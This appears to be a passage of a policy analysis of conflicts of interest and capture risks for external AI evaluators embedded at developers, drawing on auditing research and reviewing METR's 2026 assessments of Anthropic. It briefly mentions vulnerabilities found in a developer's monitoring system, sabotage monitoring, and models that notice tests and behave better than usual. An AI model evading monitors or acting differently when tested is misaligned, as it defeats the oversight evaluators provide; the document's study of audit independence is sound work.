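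The SEC is the better comparison in another respect, because developers watch evaluators at work and can judge their technical skill well. The METR employee who found new vulnerabilities in Anthropic's monitoring system demonstrated talent better than a CV could. Anthropic needs people who can do that, and it could fix the vulnerabilities before anyone exploited them. The developer's own safety teams are also the most likely to hire an evaluator, and they may prefer a candidate who has criticised the company to one who has flattered it.

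An evaluator who concludes that a release should wait, or that managers have misled the public, shows courage more than technical skill. That is unlikely to impress the developer, and the managers who approve job offers may hold it against her. The hope of a job could therefore lead her to test thoroughly but soften her conclusions. A rival developer might be glad to hire someone who wrote a harsh report, which weakens the incentive to be lenient but could also encourage exaggeration. However, an evaluator who offends one developer has few others to work for.

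Elisabeth Kempf's work on credit ratings suggests that both theories can be true in one profession. In *The Job Rating Game* (2020), she found that analysts of mortgage securities and similar products who later joined investment banks had been more accurate than colleagues rating similar securities at the same time. Accuracy evidently helped them get hired. But an analyst who is accurate in general can still make an exception for one company, and Cornaggia and colleagues found such exceptions.

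Nobody could currently repeat their study on AI evaluators, because it requires two agencies that rate the same company on the same scale, and the four assessors at OpenAI are all examining different things. If two auditors regularly answered the same question about the same model, researchers could at least check whether people who later joined the developer had judged it more leniently.

### Negotiating a job during the audit

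Evaluators who hope for a job may not know which developer will want them, or when. Once talks begin, they have a specific employer in mind, and perhaps a salary. The developer may also know what they are about to write. Bak-Coleman illustrates the danger with a hypothetical evaluator whose sister, an executive at the company he is evaluating, offers him a job at four times his salary, plus shares. He writes a favourable report and takes the job.

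A milder case arose in METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, published on 5 November 2026. One of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR disclosed this in the report's notes on its process, as Bak-Coleman points out. METR also answered "No" to a question in AEF-1, the standard from the evaluators' forum, about whether anyone working on the evaluation was also working for the developer or a direct competitor.

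Both statements can be true, because a candidate is not yet an employee. Bak-Coleman objects to the checklist question because it does not cover pending offers, recent employment or past consulting. A reader who looked only at the checklist would not have learned about the talks. METR deserves credit for disclosing them anyway, since outsiders would probably never have found out.

Bak-Coleman does not say how METR handled the talks, for example whether the evaluator gave up any of the work. METR promises to disclose the conflicts it cannot remove, so the disclosure suggests that at least part of this one remained. To judge how serious a conflict is, METR's staff are supposed to write down the conflict and what the person contributed, then ask whether a reasonable outsider who read it all would have materially less trust in the assessment. An evaluator who only ran benchmarks would worry such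 a reader much less than one who drafted the conclusions or negotiated redactions. When the talks started would matter too, because an evaluator who was already a candidate when she chose what to investigate could have influenced the assessment much more than one who became a candidate while colleagues were checking the final draft.

It is unclear which result would have pleased Anthropic. Rapid progress might appeal to investors, and the company was preparing to go public in what could be the largest share offering ever, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. But its chief executive was also calling for the industry to slow down. METR concluded that Anthropic's public risk report had understated the acceleration, a criticism that would not obviously help someone seeking a job there. This offers some reassurance about METR's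 report as a whole, but little about each team member's part in it.

Such assessments make job talks likely. During this one, which took about 11 weeks, METR's team met frequently with two Anthropic researchers. METR described them as the company's best-informed people on measuring how AI speeds up research, in a passage that thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR's own hiring process typically includes a work trial of about two days. An evaluator who spends weeks with a developer's researchers gives them much longer to judge the evaluator's work, even if nobody intends it as a trial. The six METR employees now embedded at Anthropic may give the company even more time to judge theirs.

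When an auditor's employee leaves to work for the developer being audited, the audit can suffer even if that person was fair beforehand. The developer gains someone who knows which tests the auditor uses, what it tends to miss and how it reacts to pressure. The auditor loses an experienced employee, possibly halfway through the work. A developer could use job offers to weaken an auditor deliberately, but the effect would be the same if its recruiters didn't know the candidate was evaluating the company.

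### Having recently left the developer

An auditor who used to work at the company has knowledge that outsiders lack. She may know that a dashboard is unreliable, or which team keeps the relevant records. Someone who had worked with OpenAI's logs might have spotted the missing data in the Hugging Face investigation sooner.

An auditor who used to work at the lab may be biased for or against it. She may feel loyal to old colleagues, or believe in methods she helped to design. If she left after a quarrel, she may be too ready to believe the worst about the lab. An audit organization that hired one of the researchers OpenAI dismissed would gain inside knowledge, but OpenAI could call any harsh finding revenge, and readers could not easily tell whether that was fair.

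Accountants speak of a self-review threat when someone has to judge her own earlier work. An auditor who used to work for the company may have decided years ago that a safeguard was good enough, and would now be embarrassed to find a flaw in it. Unlike the prospect of a job, this threat involves no future reward, and it persists however well or badly she got on with the company. It affects only part of an audit, so she could safely examine systems that the company built after she left.

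Bak-Coleman gives two examples of past ties that AEF-1's question about simultaneous work would miss. In one, a researcher had consulted for OpenAI on the risk that AI could be used for persuasion, and OpenAI listed him as a contributor to its GPT-4o safety document. He later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated how GPT-4o and other models handle users' mental health. The subjects are different, so he was not simply evaluating his own work, but readers might have wanted to know that he had helped OpenAI assess GPT-4o.

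The other researcher left OpenAI and joined METR, which credits him under evaluations and infrastructure in its *Frontier Risk Report*. According to Bak-Coleman, the report's AEF-1 checklist does not mention his recent employment. The report covered OpenAI and three of its competitors, so a former employee can be biased towards one company and against another in the same report. Neither example shows that a finding changed.

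### Still holding shares

Developers pay staff partly in shares to give them a stake in the company's success. Shares usually vest over several years, so employees come to own them in stages and lose the rest if they leave early. Former employees therefore tend to hold vested shares, while unvested shares matter mostly for an evaluator who has accepted a job or is on leave from one. Koivula and Tlaie note that people who join an auditor from an AI company often cannot cash out until a certain period has passed. Even those who want to sell their shares to remove the conflict may be unable to find a buyer.

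Suppose an evaluator has accepted a job at the developer that comes with shares worth $2 million at today's price, vesting evenly over four years. That is a modest grant compared with OpenAI's average. Before she starts, she finds a fault that would delay a big release by three months. If the delay permanently lowers the share price by 5%, reporting the fault in full would cost her $100,000, assuming she stays all four years, while an evaluator with no ties would lose nothing.

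The table compares her with two other evaluators who find the same fault. One left the company but still owns $1 million of its shares. The other is negotiating the same $2 million grant and thinks a frank report would cut her chance of getting it by 20 percentage points.

| Evaluator's tie to the developer | Calculation | Expected cost of reporting in full |
|---|---|---|
| No job or shares in prospect | None | $0 |
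| Owns $1 million in vested shares | 5% of $1 million | $50,000 |
| Has accepted a job with $2 million in unvested shares | 5% of $2 million | $100,000 |
| Is negotiating a job with the same grant | 20% of $2 million | $400,000 |

The negotiator has the most to lose, even though she owns no shares yet. One finding will rarely move a large company's share price by much, but it could easily determine whether the company hires her. With these grants, a 5% fall in the share price would cost the evaluator who has accepted a job only as much as a 5-percentage-point drop in the chance of an offer would cost the negotiator. A rule that bans evaluators from owning shares but allows job talks would therefore leave the larger incentive in place.

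Unvested shares can also give the holder a reason to want faults disclosed. Suppose the fault, if nobody fixes it, has a 10% chance of causing a disaster two years later that halves the share price. By then half the grant will have vested, and the evaluator may have sold it. The other $1 million would lose half its value, so her expected loss is $50,000, which offsets half of the $100,000 she would save by keeping quiet. If she could sell all her shares the week after the release, she would not have this reason to care about later disasters. Long vesting brings her interests closer to the company's long-term interests, but they still differ from the public's, because most of the harm in a disaster would fall on people who own no shares.

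At developers' recent valuations, even a tiny shareholding is worth a lot of money. A former employee who owned one hundred-thousandth of Anthropic would have held about $9.7 million at its May valuation, and a 5% fall would have cost her nearly half a million. The developers' own risk teams usually hold shares, which is one reason to want outside evaluators. An embedded evaluator who also held shares would have the same bias she is supposed to correct. Apollo keeps anyone with a financial interest in a company off its evaluations of that company.

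Shares can also give a private company power over former employees. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused risked losing vested equity. One researcher who refused believed he was giving up about $1.7 million. OpenAI dropped the terms within days and said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity. The threat could still have discouraged criticism while people believed it, and a former employee bound by such a promise could hardly have written a frank audit. An auditor that recruits from developers would do well to ask recruits what agreements they have signed as well as what shares they own.

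This conflict is easier to remove when the company is listed on a stock market. Former employees can normally sell their shares once an initial waiting period ends, so an evaluator who still owns shares after that has chosen to keep them. Selling removes her stake in the share price, but she may still hope for a job at the company, and she would still be judging former colleagues.

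## How honest auditors come to favour the company they work with

An auditor with no fee, job or shares at stake can still judge a company too kindly. The incentives described so far influence auditors who know they are softening a finding. Psychologists who study auditing think such auditors are rare, and that most biased auditors report what they honestly believe, without noticing that their beliefs have shifted in the company's favour.

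### The case for unconscious bias

In *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence*, Bazerman, Morgan and Loewenstein (1997) argued that even honest auditors cannot judge a company impartially when it hires, pays and can fire them, however hard they try. After Enron collapsed, Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore (2002) made the same point to a wider audience in *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits*. Bookkeeping is often subjective and auditors are close to their clients, so even a meticulous auditor can distort the numbers without meaning to.

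*Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) describes how honest auditors might come to favour a client, a process it calls moral seduction. It starts with ambiguous evidence. Liking a client won't make an auditor misread a bank balance of $10 million as $20 million, but it can affect her estimate of what a brand is worth or whether a customer will pay. If she would prefer one answer, she notices the evidence for it and examines the evidence against it more critically, which feels to her like ordinary care.

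AI evaluation leaves honest auditors a lot of room to favour the company. Alex Mallen, a researcher at Redwood Research, told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure test results are informative beyond the specific settings of the test. If a model misbehaves in three of 1,000 staged scenarios, the auditor has to decide, without a set rule, whether that is a warning or a quirk of the test.

Contact with the client gives the auditor a reason to prefer a favourable finding. People favour members of their own group even when they share only something trivial, and an auditor who works with a client's staff for months shares much more with them. A harsh finding would disappoint people she sees every day, whereas the investors who rely on her report are strangers.

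An honest auditor can come to favour a client through a series of small concessions. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues imagine an auditor who lets a borderline accounting practice pass in the first year. In the second year the client goes slightly over the line, and objecting would mean admitting that she should have objected before. In the third year she approves a clear violation and hopes that the client will fix it. By the fourth, she and the client are working together to hide what they did in earlier years. The researchers offer this story as a hypothesis about how Arthur Andersen came to approve Enron's accounts, and they present no record of such a sequence there.

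An AI auditor who reviews a developer's risk reports one after another could find it hard to reverse her earlier judgements. Suppose she accepts a weak argument that a monitoring system would catch most sabotage. The next report cites her acceptance and relies on the same system for a more capable model. She would now have to explain why she accepted the argument last time if she wanted to reject it.

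If this account is right, heavier penalties for dishonesty will not help much, because a biased auditor does not think of herself as dishonest. Bazerman and Loewenstein, in *The Challenge of Auditor Independence*, told the SEC to eliminate the conflicts of interest instead of pursuing better training or stronger sanctions. The 2006 paper accepts that removing every conflict would cost too much, and suggests making auditors answer to people whose respect they need and whose opinion they cannot guess. Arthur Andersen had an internal group meant to hold its auditors to high standards, but the firm's leaders overruled it on Enron.

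The theory is hard to test by asking auditors, because those who are unbiased and those who are unaware of their bias would both say they are unbiased. Experiments can instead compare what people conclude when only their employer differs.

### Experts who thought they had been hired by one side

American courts often ask psychologists how dangerous an offender is. Field studies had found that the prosecution's experts tended to give the same offenders higher risk scores than the defence's experts did. But lawyers choose their experts, so each side might have hired people who were already inclined to favour it.

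Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, ruled out this explanation by assigning the experts to sides. They paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review offenders' files, and led some to believe that the defence had hired them and others that the prosecution had. All of them scored the same four historical cases, as Big Think describes, using Hare's Psychopathy Checklist and the Static-99R, which estimates how likely a sex offender is to reoffend.

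Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher scores than those who thought they were working for the defence. The largest gap between the two groups was 0.85 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a gap that size means a randomly chosen prosecution expert would rate the offender as riskier than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no gap. The gap was generally wider on the Psychopathy Checklist, which requires judgements about traits such as lack of remorse, than on the Static-99R, which is mostly based on facts such as age and past convictions. The theory predicts this difference, since ambiguity is supposed to leave more room for bias.

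Some but not all of the experts were swayed. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, the researchers later sent participants their scores to show them how they compared. Even then, participants typically thought that people in other kinds of jobs were vulnerable, rather than themselves. A declaration of impartiality is therefore weak evidence, even when it is sincere.

Trials also differ from AI audits because each side in a trial wants its own expert to help it win. An AI auditor is asked to find out whether a system is safe, and nobody tells her to argue for the developer. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance May Be More Likely When Evidence Is Flawed* also suggests that experts may be more likely to favour the side that hired them when the evidence is weak.

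### Auditors and advisers who could not step out of their role

In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) gave five difficult accounting cases to 139 professional auditors at one of the four largest American accounting firms. They told half to imagine that the company had hired them as its auditor, and the other half to imagine working for an outside investor. Nine later withdrew their answers. Those in the auditor's role approved the company's accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those working for the investor.

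The difference is statistically significant but small, at 0.4 of an extra approval per person over five cases. When the participants made their own valuations, those in the auditor's role were slightly more generous to the company, but this difference could have been chance. Nobody had hired them, so a real client might have had more influence, but real auditors also face lawsuits if they get it wrong. The participants had just come from Arthur Andersen after its conviction and had signed a consent form titled "Auditor independence and bias", both of which probably made them more careful than usual.

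According to Accounting Today's *Paper's findings not new to profession*, the 2002 article also used 139 auditors and five cases. The two publications almost certainly report the same experiment, so they should count as one piece of evidence.

The second experiment used 112 members of the public in groups of four: a buyer, a seller and an adviser to each. They read the same information about a company that was for sale. The advisers advised their clients, then wrote an estimate of the company's value that only the experimenter would see. They could earn an extra $3 if this estimate came within $3 million of the figure set by eight professors of accounting and finance, which was $14 million.

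Sellers' advisers privately put the value at $17.6 million on average, and buyers' advisers put it at $9.8 million. The advisers knew that their role had affected their estimates, but not by how much. Buyers' advisers thought it had lowered theirs by about $0.13 million, but their average was $4.2 million below the professors' figure.

Advisers' private estimates did not differ significantly between those who earned a flat fee, those who earned more if their client got a good price, and those who hoped for future business. The researchers had expected advisers with more money at stake to be more biased. In a third experiment, some advisers never met their clients, some sat beside them, and some talked with them for a few minutes about their home towns and hobbies. Knowing the client personally made no significant difference either, but the two sides' estimates again differed widely.

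These two null results are evidence against the simplest version of the theory, in which more money or more friendship produces more bias. But each experiment had only 56 advisers spread over six conditions, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. We can also learn little from a few minutes' conversation about what happens after six months in the same office. The experiments do suggest that whom a person thinks she is working for can shift her judgement even without extra pay or friendship.

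The first experiment also failed to support one step of the argument. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues had suggested that people are more willing to accept someone else's biased proposal than to make one themselves. If so, auditors who worked out their own answer before seeing the company's should have been stricter than those who saw the company's first, but the order had no significant effect.

In an experiment published in 2002, the accounting researcher Ronald King challenged the claim that independence is psychologically impossible. Students played auditors and managers. Friendly, empty messages from the managers made the auditors too trusting, but this bias disappeared when the auditors belonged to their own group with a shared interest in being strict. If this holds outside the laboratory, an auditor's ties to her colleagues can counteract her ties to the client.

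### Repeated visits and personal ties outside the laboratory

Factory inspections offer a much larger sample. Big Western brands pay auditing firms to check whether their suppliers obey rules such as those on child labour, working hours and fire exits. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 of these audits in 66 countries. Auditors recorded fewer violations if one of them had visited the factory before. They also recorded fewer if the team had less experience or training, if it was all male, or if the factory paid for the audit itself.

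The researchers observed only how many violations auditors wrote down, since nobody inspected the factories again to check how many there were. It is reasonable to infer that familiarity made returning auditors lenient, because the finding concerns the return of a particular person and not only a repeat audit. But a returning auditor might also skip checks that she remembers the factory passing last time. That would also leave the public with an incomplete report, but because of inattention more than loyalty.

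The finding on training is as relevant to AI audits as the one on familiarity, because a new auditor who doesn't understand a developer's systems may miss more than a familiar one who has grown fond of its staff. Financial auditing shows the same trade-off. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues cite several studies in which audits got worse as the relationship with the client lengthened. But Joseph Carcello and Albert Nagy found in 2004 that fraudulent accounts were more likely in an audit firm's first three years with a client, and found no evidence that they became more likely after a long relationship.

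Yuyan Guan and colleagues (2016) studied personal ties by looking at Chinese companies whose auditors had attended the same university as a senior executive. These auditors were more likely to give a favourable opinion, especially when the company was in financial trouble, and the companies more often had to correct their profits downwards later. The corrections suggest that the auditors were not simply better informed. The study used a shared university as a stand-in for friendship, though, and some of these auditors and executives may hardly have known each other.

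Michael Bamber and Venkataraman Iyer (2007) asked practising auditors how closely they identified with a client. Those who identified more closely with the client were more willing to accept its preferred accounting treatment. Experienced auditors, and those with a strong sense of belonging to their profession, were less willing. A survey like this cannot show which attitude came first, but the result is consistent with King's experiment with groups of auditors.

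### Inspectors who live beside the reactor

Embedding has a precedent in nuclear power, and Bak-Coleman thinks the AI evaluators' proposal borrows from it "not so discreetly". The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began stationing resident inspectors at power plants in the late 1970s and expanded the scheme after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. Plants normally have at least two resident inspectors. They work there every day, can go where they like, and can watch operators respond to a fault as it happens, which an inspector who visits twice a year will rarely see.

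The NRC has long treated familiarity as a risk of this arrangement. It has traditionally allowed inspectors to stay at one plant for no more than seven years, and it bars them from owning shares in the companies they oversee. Its managers also visit to check that inspectors remain objective. The seven-year limit is evidence of the regulator's concern, but it doesn't show whether or when inspectors become lenient.

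The best-known failure of resident inspection happened at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. In March 2002 workers discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold back the coolant. The corrosion had gone on for years while inspectors worked on site.

A 2004 report by the General Accounting Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, found that NRC staff, including inspectors at the plant, had seen signs of the corrosion without recognising how serious they were. The NRC also regarded the plant as a good performer, so it inspected it less and asked fewer questions. The plant's reputation evidently shaped how staff read ambiguous evidence. It is unknown whether personal loyalty played any part, and a lack of training on this kind of corrosion is at least as good an explanation.

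### The New York Fed's examiners

Anthropic itself compared its embedded evaluators to bank supervisors. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York supervises some of the largest American banks and has kept teams of examiners inside them. After the 2008 crisis, the New York Fed's president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why the examiners had not been more effective.

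Beim interviewed staff and finished his report in 2009. He found that supervisors deferred too much to the banks, which made them less forceful in finding problems and following them up. One employee told him they saw capture set in within three weeks of starting the job. Staff also said that they were afraid to speak up and that managers wanted consensus before acting. This culture could have weakened supervision even if the examiners had worked in a different building.

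Beim inferred that deference had weakened supervision, but he relied on the recollections of people inside the organisation, and hindsight may have influenced some of them. He did not compare embedded examiners with others who supervised similar banks from outside, so the report cannot show how much of the deference came from being embedded.

Carmen Segarra, a lawyer, joined the New York Fed in October 2011, when it was hiring specialists to strengthen its supervision. She worked on its team at Goldman Sachs and concluded that Goldman lacked an adequate firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest. According to Segarra, her superiors pressed her to change this finding and had her dismissed in May 2012 because she refused. The New York Fed rejected her criticism of its supervision and said it had dismissed her for poor performance. A judge threw out her lawsuit in 2014 because the law she relied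 on did not cover her claim, which left the factual dispute unresolved.

Segarra had secretly recorded about 46 hours of conversations, and ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* published parts of them in September 2014. In one conversation, a senior supervisor called a transaction between Goldman and the Spanish bank Santander "legal but shady". The Fed asked questions about the transaction but did not stop it. In the recordings, her superiors also tried to persuade her that her conclusion about Goldman's policy was too strong.

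The recordings are better evidence of what people said than memories are, but they do not show why people said it. Segarra's superiors may have become too comfortable with Goldman, or they may have thought that a new colleague was overstating her case. A supervisor who does not favour the company may also let a deal go ahead because there is no legal ground to stop it. The recordings are also selective, because Segarra chose what to record and journalists chose what to broadcast. The episode does show that an overseer's own managers can resist a blunt finding before it reaches the company.

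Other evidence supports close supervision. Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser (2020) compared the largest banks in each Federal Reserve district, which receive more attention from supervisors, with banks of similar size that rank lower in their own districts. The banks that got more attention held loans that were less risky, and they did not grow more slowly. All three economists had worked at the New York Fed, and the study measures the effect of more attention, not of placing supervisors inside the bank. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that bank supervisors are generally too captured to be useful.

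### The embedded AI evaluator

AI evaluators who work on site can learn things that no test of a finished model would reveal. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version of a model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A model can do harm inside the company before its release. Much of the risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model. Models may also notice a test and behave better than usual. Apollo sells embedded evaluations, so it benefits from this conclusion, but the argument does not depend on trusting Apollo.

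Working inside the company also helps an evaluator interpret what she finds. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that employee-like access could help researchers tell whether a troubling incident was isolated or part of a wider problem. An outsider who reads one alarming transcript can only guess which it is, but someone who has watched the training run can look for similar behaviour elsewhere and ask the engineers what changed that week.

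A drawback of placing evaluators inside a company is that they may come to see it as its staff do. The six METR employees at Anthropic have been there only since October, and nobody has measured whether their judgement has changed. The comparisons with bank examiners and nuclear inspectors give reasons to expect some effect, though the cases differ. Examiners and inspectors have public authority behind them, which the six from METR lack. On the other hand, METR pays the six and they presumably think of themselves as working for METR, which should help protect their judgement if the role experiments are a good guide.

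Auditors also deal mostly with Anthropic's safety staff, who may be as worried about AI as they are. An auditor who shares their fears, went to the same conferences and now eats lunch with them is likely to become loyal to the safety team before she becomes loyal to the company. She might then be willing to criticise a decision by senior management but find it harder to write that the team's monitoring system is poor, because she knows how hard her friends worked on it and how few people the company gave them.

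The evaluator's friends may be right that they did well with what they had, and their account may belong in the report, but the public wants to know whether the monitoring works. Their account can turn into a finding that the system is adequate without anyone deciding to mislead. Her closeness to the safety team can also bias her against management. If the team is losing an argument with management, it could use a sympathetic evaluator to continue it in public, and she might accept the team's version too easily.

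Shared beliefs can bias an audit even when the people involved have never met. If the evaluator and the safety team both think that scheming is the greatest danger, they may design excellent tests for it together and neglect a more mundane risk, such as a contractor with too much access. Neither would notice, because each would take the other's agreement as confirmation. Some auditors also have close ties to one another, as well as to the developers and the same funders. Bak-Coleman found that a METR board member and former METR chief operating officer had earlier been a founding adviser at Transluce. Both organisations are now examining OpenAI, and their agreement on a finding would be more convincing if they had fewer people and assumptions in common.

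Keeping the team's work from METR's other employees protects Anthropic's secrets, but it may make the problem worse, because it cuts the six off from the colleagues best placed to tell them that they are becoming too trusting. The six can still form a group of their own, like the strict auditors in King's experiment, but they all work in the same building and hear the same explanations.

Some loss of objectivity can still be worth accepting. Suppose a developer has 20 serious weaknesses. An outside team with limited access finds eight and describes seven of them in full. An embedded team finds 14, softens four because it has grown sympathetic, and describes ten in full. The embedded team is more biased, but it gives readers a full account of three more weaknesses. Readers would learn less from the embedded team only if it softened more than half of its findings.

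Such a count treats all weaknesses as equal, but bias probably affects some more than others. An evaluator has little reason to soften a minor flaw that the company will fix quickly, but much more reason to soften one that would delay a release and embarrass people she likes. If the four softened weaknesses include one like that, the outsiders' shorter report could be more useful. Readers may also trust the embedded team more because it had employee-level access, which would make any false reassurance from it more harmful.

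An evaluator learns most about a company's systems in her first months, while her ties to its staff can keep growing for years. This is one argument for limiting the length of postings, as the NRC does, although too short a limit would remove evaluators just as they become useful. An evaluator could also write down which results would lead her to call a safeguard inadequate, and show this to someone outside the company, before she gets to know the people who built it or sees the test results.

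## What external reviewers have reported about AI developers

External auditors have now published enough about AI developers for outsiders to look for signs that the auditors have grown too close to them. If an auditor favoured a developer, we would expect its conclusions to follow the developer's public statements and its criticisms to concern matters of little consequence to the developer. METR, which takes no fees for such work, wrote most of the detailed reviews.

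### The May 2026 review of Anthropic's evidence

In a risk report dated February 2026, Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development (R&D). METR accepted that conclusion in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published on 8 May, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to establish it.

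Most of Anthropic's tests of what its models could do on their own had become too easy, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level Anthropic researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest probability employees could choose was "<50%", so someone who thought the chance was 1% would have given the same answer as someone who thought it was 45%.

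Five Anthropic employees initially gave answers that implied more risk. Anthropic contacted them, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR objected that people may feel pressure to sound reassuring in a conversation, especially when the company contacts only those who gave such answers. METR had no reason to think the pressure was strong in this case, but it saw only summaries of the exchanges. Anthropic had also counted one of the five as saying that the model fell short, although that person had never directly said so.

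METR agreed with Anthropic anyway because it had tested Opus 4.6 itself and because people had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a field of research. This reasoning is sensible, but it works only for a model already in use. Without this outside evidence, METR wrote, it would probably have asked for much more information and might have rated some problems "critical", its label for flaws serious enough to make it disagree with a key conclusion. The review also did not cover Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that Anthropic already had by then.

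Anthropic gave METR the survey questions, some results from its monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up research, and an internal review of the report. METR also used answers to more than two dozen questions from an earlier review. Anthropic removed nothing from METR's text, but it had the right to veto publication. It let METR say publicly throughout the process that a review was under way, so a veto would have been noticeable. METR says it wants future agreements to allow redactions but not a veto.

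METR wrote two versions of the review. It sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March, a draft on 14 April and both finished versions on 27 April. The original covers Anthropic's report as it stood that day. In the updated version, METR assumes that Anthropic will make certain corrections, and so drops two criticisms. One was about the missing answer. The other was that Anthropic had left out the word "modest" when describing the software improvements, which slightly overstated the survey's results. The summary of the updated version therefore includes no criticism of how Anthropic presented its evidence, while the original reports a significant problem. METR recommends that readers use the original.

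An auditor eager to please could have published only the updated version. It would have been entirely accurate once Anthropic had made its corrections, but few readers would have learned about the miscount. METR published both versions, which is good evidence that it was not trying to protect Anthropic. However, a hurried reader who sees "agree" beside the main claim may still take it as approval of Anthropic's reasoning.

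### The November 2026 finding that progress had doubled

METR's next large project at Anthropic went much deeper. For 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on unreleased models, computing power, headcount and AI use. Anthropic gave METR free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data. METR disclosed that one of the evaluators was discussing a job with Anthropic.

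METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. The estimate relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. Since October 2025, that number had grown at 1.9 times its earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

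The interval applies to one way of doing the analysis. Bot Mutiny reports that other choices produced estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers produced 1.4. METR said this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, which would exaggerate the growth since then, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

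Donors who worry about AI might welcome news of a dramatic acceleration, so it counts in METR's favour that it also published the less dramatic estimates. Its team had not expected a substantial acceleration, according to thezvi. The Indian Express reports that employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, double the figure staff gave for a previous model a few months earlier. METR called such reports hard to interpret, consistent with its criticism of the staff survey in May.

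Anthropic had the right to redact any nonpublic information, but METR could tell readers whether Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and said that the public now had to rely on METR's judgement much more than would be ideal.

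Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but wrote that the redacted material was commercially sensitive and that publishing it risked giving other developers a roadmap for going faster, which would make the danger worse. He said that METR had complete independence to form its own conclusions, and that many of them matched his own.

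The argument about a roadmap is reasonable, because competitors would want an explanation of what speeds up AI research. But the same redactions protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and outsiders cannot tell how much each reason mattered. Anthropic was also planning to sell shares to the public later that month, according to NDTV. Investors could read that the company's progress had doubled but could not examine most of the evidence. Thezvi suggested that Congress subpoena the full report. Legislators could then check METR's reasoning without giving the details to Anthropic's rivals.

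Redactions had mattered much less in METR's 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5. METR's Lucas Sato explained afterwards that the published version left out details of a checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report. None of this had affected the conclusions. METR saw far more sensitive material in the autumn of 2026, so there was more to remove, and the difference does not show that Anthropic is more secretive than OpenAI. For the same reason, the lack of redactions in the May review is weak evidence of openness.

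The findings also depended on what Anthropic chose to provide, and it refused a small number of METR's requests for data. METR found no bottleneck likely to stop further progress in the next 12 months, but its understanding of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times as more detailed information arrived, and more data might have changed it again. Even with unusually good access, METR could not be sure that it had seen enough, though this doesn't mean that Anthropic steered it towards an answer.

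### Why Anthropic's own figure was lower

The doubling METR reported seems to contradict what Anthropic said over the summer. In its August risk report, the company said that AI had made its research significantly faster but that it did not yet believe AI had doubled the pace of that work, according to Benzinga (2026). In September, Anthropic put the speedup at 1.5 times or more in the safety document for Claude Opus 5.5, thezvi reports, so it still wasn't claiming a doubling.

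METR and Anthropic measured different things. METR compared Anthropic's current progress with its progress in an earlier period, whatever the cause of the change. Anthropic compared its current research with the same research done without AI. A company could double its pace partly by hiring better researchers, and AI would then account for only part of the increase.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, though it was very unsure. If progress has doubled from one unit a year to two, AI accounts for 0.8 of the extra unit. Without that contribution, Anthropic would make 1.2 units a year, so AI makes its progress about 1.7 times as fast (2 divided by 1.2). On these assumptions, METR's doubling is compatible with both of Anthropic's statements.

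| Current pace compared with the earlier period | Pace without AI's share of the acceleration | Speedup due to AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.06 | 1.2 times |
| 2 times | 1.2 | 1.7 times |
| 3 times | 1.4 | 2.1 times |

The first and last rows use the ends of the range that METR said would not surprise it. The speedup due to AI reaches 2x only if the overall pace has risen to about 2.7 times its earlier level. This calculation is slightly too generous to Anthropic, because its staff already used some AI in the earlier period, so the true pace without AI would be lower.

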